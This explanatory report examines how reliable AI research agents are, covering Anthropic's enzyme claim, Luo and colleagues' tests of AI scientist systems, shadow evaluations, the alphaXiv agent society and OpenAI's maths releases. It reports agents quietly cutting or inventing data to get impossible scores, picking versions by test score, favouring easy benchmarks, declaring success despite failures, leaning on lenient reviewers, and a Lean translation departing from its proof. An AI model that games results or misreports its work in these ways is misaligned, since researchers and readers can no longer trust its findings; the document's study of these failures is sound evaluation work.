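NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic's scientists also did the laboratory experiments. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it as part of a new system. Researchers do not yet know what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

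Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He said they had found the pattern more than a year earlier but had not published it (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The group had regularly used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have used this material to train later models.

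Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists could not see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the group's work.

If Mestre's account is right, his group found the system first, whether or not Claude had seen its findings. Claude's independence does matter for judging its ability. If Claude had no access to the findings, it found in less than a day something that specialists had been studying for years. The result is much weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries if it had learned the findings in training.

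Dated notes and drafts could show when the Copenhagen group found the pattern, but outsiders would need access to Anthropic's training data to check whether Claude had seen it. A leading mathematician has raised a similar worry about a problem OpenAI says it solved, because he had been using the company's AI to work on the same problem.

Anthropic's biologists had also decided before the search began to look among reverse transcriptases. An agent that picks the best candidate from a family of enzymes has a narrower task than one that must decide which part of biology to study.

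### How far autonomy reaches in late 2026

In machine learning, an agent can now turn a broad topic into a finished manuscript without anyone editing the work along the way. Explore Science's system came close to this in research on human participants, using tasks and an online experiment that people had prepared. In the biology projects, agents proposed experiments and analysed data, but people did the laboratory work.

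King wrote in August 2026 that most AI systems in science still automate a single task, and that the main problem is integrating the parts. He thinks human scientists are still better at understanding the physical side of experiments and at identifying questions that are both important and tractable. He also says that a language model can write a research paper without being an AI scientist.

Agents may now be able to do more than the systems in the table. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Co-Scientist used Google's Gemini 2.0. All three companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones. *Nature* published the paper on The AI Scientist eight months after receiving it in July 2025.

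Anthropic's enzyme search is more recent and much larger, but the company has not published it in a peer-reviewed journal. People decided where to look. The agents then spent 21 hours on an analysis that Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and people tested the result in the laboratory.

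## Errors observed when one system runs the study and reports it

People chose which of The AI Scientist's manuscripts to submit to a workshop, so those papers are weak evidence of the mistakes the system usually makes. Researchers have since looked for such mistakes more directly, by giving agents tasks with known answers, asking experts to grade the agents' papers, or rerunning the code behind them.

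### A puzzle that no model had seen

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, two open-source systems that take a machine learning study from a research question to a finished paper.

Language models are trained on much of the internet, so a system that does well on a familiar task may just be reproducing published results. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a puzzle. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop programs that could learn the rule from labelled examples.

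Machine learning researchers usually split their examples into three sets. The program learns from the training set, and the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set. They save the test set until the end, to see how the program performs on examples that were not used to develop it.

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults, each of which can make a method seem better than it is:

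- choosing favourable benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods
- data leakage, which means letting information from the test set into the program's development
- misusing metrics, for example by reporting only the measure of success that looks best
- selecting results after the fact, by trying many versions and reporting the one with the best test score

### Easy datasets and convenient measures

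To study how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets that ranged from easy to extremely hard. They gave the datasets meaningless names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. Each system had 2,000 runs. In half of them, the list also included the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each dataset, and these scores were higher for easier datasets.

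Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four of the 20 datasets on the list. It did so in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice with the scores visible, whereas random choice would do so about once in 4,845 runs. Hiding the scores made little difference. The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy datasets, but it was a careless way to decide what evidence to collect.

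The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets when it could see the scores. The easiest of the five levels made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Luo and colleagues stopped these runs before any experiments, so the system could not have been choosing datasets to protect a result of its own. A paper based on those choices would still test its method mainly on datasets where success was easy.

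The test of metrics used two invented but equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. Wrong labels deliberately added to the test set made one measure come out lower than the other. A system trying to look good would report only the higher score.

The order of the instructions mattered more. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher, but three runs are too few to suggest a pattern. The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting measures that nobody had asked for. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate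 misuse in either system.

### Impossible scores

Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by reversing 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. A program that had learned the true rule would disagree with every reversed label, so it could score at most 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers.

The researchers ran each system 20 times and found no case of peeking at test data. The summary of a talk about the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), nevertheless lists it among the systems' faults.

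The systems also used only part of the data supplied or made up their own, which was arguably worse. Five of The AI Scientist's runs scored above the limit, including three at 100%. It had cut or invented data in all five, even though its instructions included code for loading the full dataset. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one run, which scored 71% against a limit of 70%. In another it generated its own data, and the execution log recorded the reason as faster training or prototyping.

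Neither of those Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes omitted it too. A reader would have seen a perfect score on a benchmark that the system had not properly used. If a researcher did this knowingly, a university might investigate her for falsification. Luo and colleagues attribute the systems' behavior to internal feedback that rewards high scores without enforcing the planned procedure.

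### Selection by test score

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist both have a language model judge which version of an experiment to develop or report. To find out whether test scores influence this judgement, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and five versions of each project. They ranked the versions from best to worst, with the same order on the training, validation and test sets.

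They then swapped only the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and so on down the list. A judge that ignored the test set would choose the same versions as before.

| Version, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist, real scores | The AI Scientist, swapped scores |
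|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist never chose the version with the worst training and validation scores before the swap, but chose it almost half the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's choices changed in the same direction, but less.

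A sensible person who saw all three scores might also distrust a version that did well in training and badly on the test, because it may have memorised its training examples. The mistake is to show test scores to whoever chooses the version. Once those scores influence the choice, the chosen version's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will perform on new data.

### The best-of-ten error

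Suppose an agent tests an idea that has no real effect, and each run has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. If the agent does one run and reports it, it makes a false finding 5% of the time. If it does ten independent runs and reports the best, that rises to about 40%, the same as for the bacterium team that examined ten outcomes. This best-of-ten error can happen even if the agent carries out every run correctly and describes the reported run accurately.

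The error does more damage when good ideas are rare. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, ten of which are right, and a single run detects a real effect 80% of the time. With one run per idea, the agent would average eight true findings and between four and five false ones. If it takes the best of ten runs for every idea, it finds nearly all ten real effects but also about 36 false ones, so almost four fifths of its positive findings are wrong.

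Someone who knows about all ten runs can correct for them. The agent could require each run to meet a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%. Or it could repeat the winning run once on new data and report the result either way. A false finding would pass this second test only 5% of the time, so the overall chance of one would fall to 2%. A reader who sees only the winning run cannot tell that either precaution is needed.

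Machine learning papers often compare scores instead of testing for significance, but luck affects these comparisons in a similar way. If ten programs are equally good and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the programs' true level. The versions an agent tries usually share code and data, so they are not fully independent, and the inflation is probably smaller. For the same reason, the 40% figure is an illustration, not a measured error rate for either system.

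Developers can make the same mistake with whole papers by announcing the one that a conference accepted and not reporting the rest. Some disclose their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with six cooperating agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. Agents4Science, a venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the fourth. One recurring fault was the agents' tendency to declare success despite obvious failures.

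Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports all five final runs of a system that chose its own questions. In each run, a model from a different family reran the study from its records before the agent revised the paper. All five runs produced a paper, and outside AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard. But those reviewers read only the papers, and Fujimura had already used 13 development runs to settle on the instructions.

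### What a reviewer can see in the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without. When a fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they inserted it by hand and altered the logs to match. Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked for the fault, first with only the paper and then with the execution logs and code as well.

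| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The paper alone was almost useless to the reviewer, since guessing would score 50%. With the logs and code, the reviewer found 78% of the faults, up from 47%. Detection of data leakage improved most, because the code shows which data a program trained on.

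The reviewer is unreliable even with logs and code. If it checked a faultless project for all four faults and its false alarms were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm about 77% of the time. Luo and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who might do better with the same records but would need much longer to read them. Some faults would also not appear in a log.

### Two papers graded by experts

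Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a harder task. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data have changed from the expected data.

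In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of a research paper, but not the paper itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional computing credits and internet access, but could not look up the answers online. The teams who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

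Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and proposed ideas close to those of the original authors. But the agents dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings.

Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected to an agent's conclusion that there was no usable signal inside a model. According to Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a* (2026), the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and found that they did not work. Its experiments supported only the claim that those signals had failed.

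The agents also gave up too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, and from outside AI tools. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. R&D World reports that when the outside tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. A reviewer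 with the power to reject the work might have forced the agents to start again.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their work, though lack of time does not explain why the agents left time and money unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, so its account of what went wrong is not based only on the grades.

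### A society of 936 agents

In a much larger experiment, which ran for 12 weeks from August 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, agents could criticise one another. Thirty-five laboratories chose broad themes, AI models and budgets for 936 agents. Times Higher Education reports that each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication while exchanging criticism and code with others. The agents published 936 studies and sent about 9,500 messages.

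The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. Two AI judges scored the papers without knowing who had written them. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives the averages out of ten in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
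| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' large lead on rigour calls for caution, because the judges rated the text of the papers, and Luo and colleagues had found that an AI reviewer with only the text detects methodological faults about as well as random guessing. The organisers acknowledge that agents often overstated null findings and missed errors in experimental code when evaluation relied on the text alone. A paper can describe its methods carefully even if the code did something else. AI judges may also favour the way AI models write.

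The scores probably understate the gap in novelty. According to Times Higher Education, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, agents tended to choose small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Hundreds of agents working this way add less than their paper count suggests, and a flaw in a popular benchmark could affect many of their results.

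Some of the agents' habits were better than those of human researchers. They routinely corrected their preliminary claims in public, and in some groups they acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" as soon as it found a mistake. A scientist might worry that such a correction would hurt her reputation, but an agent has little reason to.

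In the final week, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers ran the code and checked it against the data, and found flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms were checked in this way, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. The article does not specify whether this was the author's conclusion, which would mean that about half of these papers were wrong, or the reviewer's, which would mean that about half of the criticisms were wrong. In either case, the figure is not an error rate for all 936 studies, because reviewers had already raised doubts about these cases.

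All the studies were computational, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. The organisers' report has not been peer reviewed. Its most useful result for judging reliability is that discussion among agents did not ensure rigour, and running the code exposed errors that discussion had missed.

### The A-Lab's new materials

A robotic laboratory in California had already shown how a system can misjudge physical experiments. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab had attempted 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. The targets came from computer predictions. The A-Lab chose recipes with the help of models trained on published papers, and robots mixed and heated the powders.

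The laboratory then passed X-rays through each powder to determine what it had made. It measured how the X-rays scattered, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the attempt counted as a success.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined the data and argued in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the automated fits between the measured and expected patterns were poor. The more basic problem was that the predictions had assumed each metal in a compound occupies its own positions in the crystal. Two similar metals often share positions at random, which is called disorder. About two thirds of the claimed successes were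 probably disordered compounds that were already known.

The Berkeley group accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended its claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds. *Nature* later published a correction to the paper.

The prediction and the analysis both assumed an ordered crystal, so the analysis was unlikely to expose the error. The software searched for the predicted crystal and often found a close enough match. More robots or more samples would have repeated the mistake. People at Berkeley wrote and submitted the paper without noticing the error, which chemists with no stake in the claim later found.

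### How people compare

Human researchers commit most of these errors as well. In 2012 the psychologist Leslie John and her colleagues published a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, about half of whom admitted to selectively reporting studies that "worked". Of the 100 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated in 2015, 97% had originally reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Selective reporting and small samples are two likely causes of the difference.

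Data leakage is also common in human work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both later worked on the shadow evaluations, found in 2023 that earlier reviews had identified it in nearly 300 papers across 17 fields. The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested did well on data leakage.

In seven of the 40 leakage tests, a system cut down the dataset or generated its own. By comparison, in Daniele Fanelli's 2009 analysis of surveys, about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The comparison is rough, because scientists may not confess and the systems sometimes disclosed what they had done. Even so, assuming that a paper used the data it names is riskier with these systems than with most human authors.

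Nobody gave human researchers the coloured-shape puzzle, so Luo and colleagues' figures cannot show whether people would have chosen datasets or results more carefully. Shadow evaluations have no human comparison group either. The alphaXiv experiment compared agents and people on the same scale, but the scores were the opinions of AI judges.

### What better models would change

Many of these failures seem to come from the limits of particular models. A more capable model should be less likely to take the first four items on a list, fail to follow an instruction about page length or leave half its budget unspent. The alphaXiv organisers expect stronger models to reduce many of the coding errors they saw. Luo and colleagues ran part of The AI Scientist on OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now far behind the best models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

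Poor judgement about what is worth studying may last longer. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that it comes from how developers train language models. The models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of a laboratory's practical knowledge. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer, which tends to favour familiar ideas. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged. Chauhan likewise warns in *Dead Science Walking* that agents will inherit the literature's bias towards positive results. Developers could change the training, but a larger model trained in the same way may have the same preferences.

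Adding a critic may not help much. Bisht and colleagues point out that a built-in critic can only choose among the ideas the underlying model produces. They cite an analysis in which the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. This suggests that developers will gain more from a better model than from another round of review by the same one. A critic that uses the same model as the author is also likely to miss the same errors.

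A more capable agent can still make the best-of-ten error. If it does 100 runs in the time an older agent took for ten and reports only the best, the chance of a false finding rises from 40% to over 99%. It may also write a more convincing explanation of the lucky result. The agents in the shadow evaluations decided which of their reviewers' criticisms mattered and when the work was finished, so a better model might not have obeyed the reviewers either.

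Developers could reduce this danger now by hiding test scores from the part of the system that chooses what to report. But someone outside the system would have to keep the test set, because an agent that has the file can score its own program and try again if the score is poor.

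## Checking work that no person did

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model and named no human author. A reader who doubts a step in an ordinary proof can ask the mathematician who worked it out. No person had worked out these proofs, so readers had to judge them from the manuscripts and any accompanying computer checks.

### Four ways to check a result

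People can check an agent's study by reading the paper, rerunning the code or repeating the experiment. If the result is a mathematical proof, they can also formally verify it by translating it into a language such as Lean and having a computer check it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | The argument makes sense as written | Anything the paper leaves out | Expert time, from hours to years |
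| Rerunning the code | The code and data produce the reported numbers | Bad data, mistaken assumptions, unreported runs | Computing time |
| Repeating the experiment | The effect appears again in new data | A flaw that both experiments share | Often as much as the original experiment |
| Formal verification | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that differs from the intended one | Once years of expert work, now hours of computing for some proofs |

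Reading the paper is the weakest check on an experiment. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers detected flaws in method about as well as guessing would. Rerunning the code can show that the reported numbers are wrong, but it repeats any mistaken assumption in the software. For example, someone who reran the A-Lab's analysis would probably have found the same 41 compounds.

Repeating the experiment can expose such mistakes if the second team uses different equipment, as ICARUS did with its own detector. But repetition is expensive, and cheaper agents do not lower the cost much. In Explore Science's psychology studies, the participants cost far more than the agents, and a laboratory repeating the work would have to pay for participants again.

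Formal verification gives more certainty than the other three, but only about whether conclusions follow logically from their premises. It was also very slow until recently. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, so his total implies 40 hours per textbook page.

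OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did the job in 17 hours. The comparison may exaggerate the saving, because 17 hours is elapsed time and several copies of a model can work at once. Still, Cook has used AI to write formal proofs for a blog post, which he would not have done if each had cost him a week's salary.

### How Lean checks a proof

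A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and a proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or steps it has already accepted. If a sign error breaks the argument, some later step will not follow and Lean will reject the proof.

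A reader who trusts the kernel can rely on a proof of any length, even from a source she knows nothing about. She still has to look out for shortcuts, such as the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof, or a convenient assumption added as an extra axiom. Both are easy to search for.

### What a passed check leaves open

Lean's kernel checks the proof of the statement in the file, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd", the proof takes one line, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean would accept that proof, and the theorem could still be called Goldbach's conjecture.

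Real mistakes are harder to spot. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers told an AI auditor to look for subtle errors in each statement and the definitions it relies on. They said they would welcome a simple proof of any of these difficult theorems, since it would suggest the formal statement was wrong.

Even if the statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a school-level example. They took the true claim that

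x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

and a false proof of it, which factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the left-hand side is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the proof in Lean. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as a check on the written proof would have been misled.

An AI system that translates proofs into Lean can change the reasoning without any intention to deceive. It revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator for all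 texts, but people can still compare one paper with its code.

Some tools help them do so. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which checks separately whether a Lean proof is complete and whether its statement matches the paper's. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to its source in the paper, so that the author can confirm the translation without reading the Lean proof. On a paper about neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones. But this method needs an author who knows what each assumption was supposed to mean, and OpenAI's manuscripts have no such author.

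Lean also cannot show that a result is new or important. It would accept a proof that 7 + 5 = 12, or one copied from an old journal without credit.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI released a smaller batch of proofs in early August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an early version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The company wrote that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about, but added, "we take responsibility for their correctness." According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main Lean files contained no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and no extra axioms.

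Mathematicians complained instead about missing credit. Howlett describes two cases in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. In one, Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He thought this pointed to research misconduct.

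Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the key step in a result about mathematical groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity. The announcement had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, a claim OpenAI later corrected.

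OpenAI had promised that the proofs were correct, and they could be correct even if Miller was right about the credit. The US misconduct regulation covers research with public health funding, so it gives him no obvious route for a complaint. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also did not say how many problems it had paid to run the model on without success.

### Advice from nine mathematicians

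OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. Two weeks later it said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it had not yet published their proofs.

The company had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. The group has no power over any company, and it states that each company is responsible for its own decisions.

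AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and to release any results they get anyway as soon as possible. AGMAI says a mathematician who fully understands a proof should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the proof, it says the company should do much more, including paying for the work needed to understand it.

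### The October release and the sign error

OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts a week after the group published its recommendations. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the results into 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

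OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) cites OpenAI's record of changes, which attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

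Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the sign error, while Techno-Science says only that someone identified it. Neither outlet names who found it or says whether they worked for OpenAI. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had had time to read most of the others.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could have problems, promised to fix them quickly, and described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. This is a weaker commitment than in August, when it took responsibility for the correctness of ten results, all of them formalised.

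The number of problems the model attempted matters mainly for the unformalised results. A valid proof is still valid if the model failed at everything else. But suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and for 2% of the other 3,700 it produces a wrong proof that looks right. Then 74 of its 374 apparent successes, about one in five, would be false. Lean would reject those 74 proofs, but without it, readers would have to find them. Nobody knows the real figures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

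### How far OpenAI followed the advice

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Released results from a private model |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write proofs up as normal mathematical papers | Published papers of very uneven quality |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, kept old versions public and said it was exploring alternatives |
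| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave average computing time and ten summaries of reasoning, but no prompts |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones failed | Gave the approximate number attempted |
| Support human understanding, with independent bodies distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

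OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company ignored some of that advice by leaving out the prompts and computing time for each problem. The Association for Human Mathematics went further, accusing OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central point about private models and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). The advisory group said its involvement was not an endorsement of the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

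OpenAI followed part of the advice, but not the request the group put first. Leaving out the prompts is harder to excuse than leaving proofs unformalised, because if nearly every paper came from a single prompt, publishing the prompts would have taken very little work.

### How long the reading would take

In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in research-level mathematics is hard to establish without expert review, and the October release would need a lot of that review.

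Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in an article republished by ACS (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results. That is 42% of the 719 remaining manuscripts, so the company seems to count one main result per manuscript. The other 419 have no Lean proof of their main result. The following estimate also assumes that:

- these manuscripts average 25 pages, like the August results, which filled nearly 250 pages between the ten of them
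- one expert reads every page once
- a working year has 1,600 hours

| Reading time per page | Time per manuscript | Total for 419 manuscripts | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.5 hours | 5,200 hours | 3 |
| 2 hours | 50 hours | 21,000 hours | 13 |
| 5 hours | 125 hours | 52,000 hours | 33 |

The reading times are guesses, though two hours is plausible for carefully checking an unfamiliar proof. The total would double with two readers per manuscript, and fall if manuscripts in the same family share much of their argument. The total excludes the time to find the right expert and search for earlier work.

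Bad writing would raise the figure. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop and he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. One of Lee's colleagues could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Checking a 25-page manuscript at two hours a page takes 50 hours, whereas the model took about three hours to produce an average result. A certifying author, a proposed role for someone who vouches for an AI-produced paper without claiming to have written it, would have to spend those 50 hours on every paper. When a result has been formalised in Lean, an expert can instead compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper. If that takes two hours, checking the 300 formalised results takes 600 hours instead of 15,000. The expert would then know that the theorems were true, but not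 that the written proofs were correct.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

The Navier–Stokes question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI answered that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean proof.

On the day of the October release, Bastounis and colleagues reported that the paper and the Lean code did not match. One step in the paper, Lemma 8.6, concerns the solution of a simpler equation with a given input. According to the paper, controlling the solution's first m derivatives requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves less. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

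They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference still matters, because a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work cannot cite the Lean proof to support it.

When the researchers asked Astra about these two steps, it pointed out the discrepancies within four minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer. OpenAI could have made the same comparison before publishing.

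### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Prize problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians want to know whether its equations define a consistent theory without any approximations. OpenAI said its model had proved that they do. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who decided to withhold it until they were convinced it was correct. The advisory group called for the proof's immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit.

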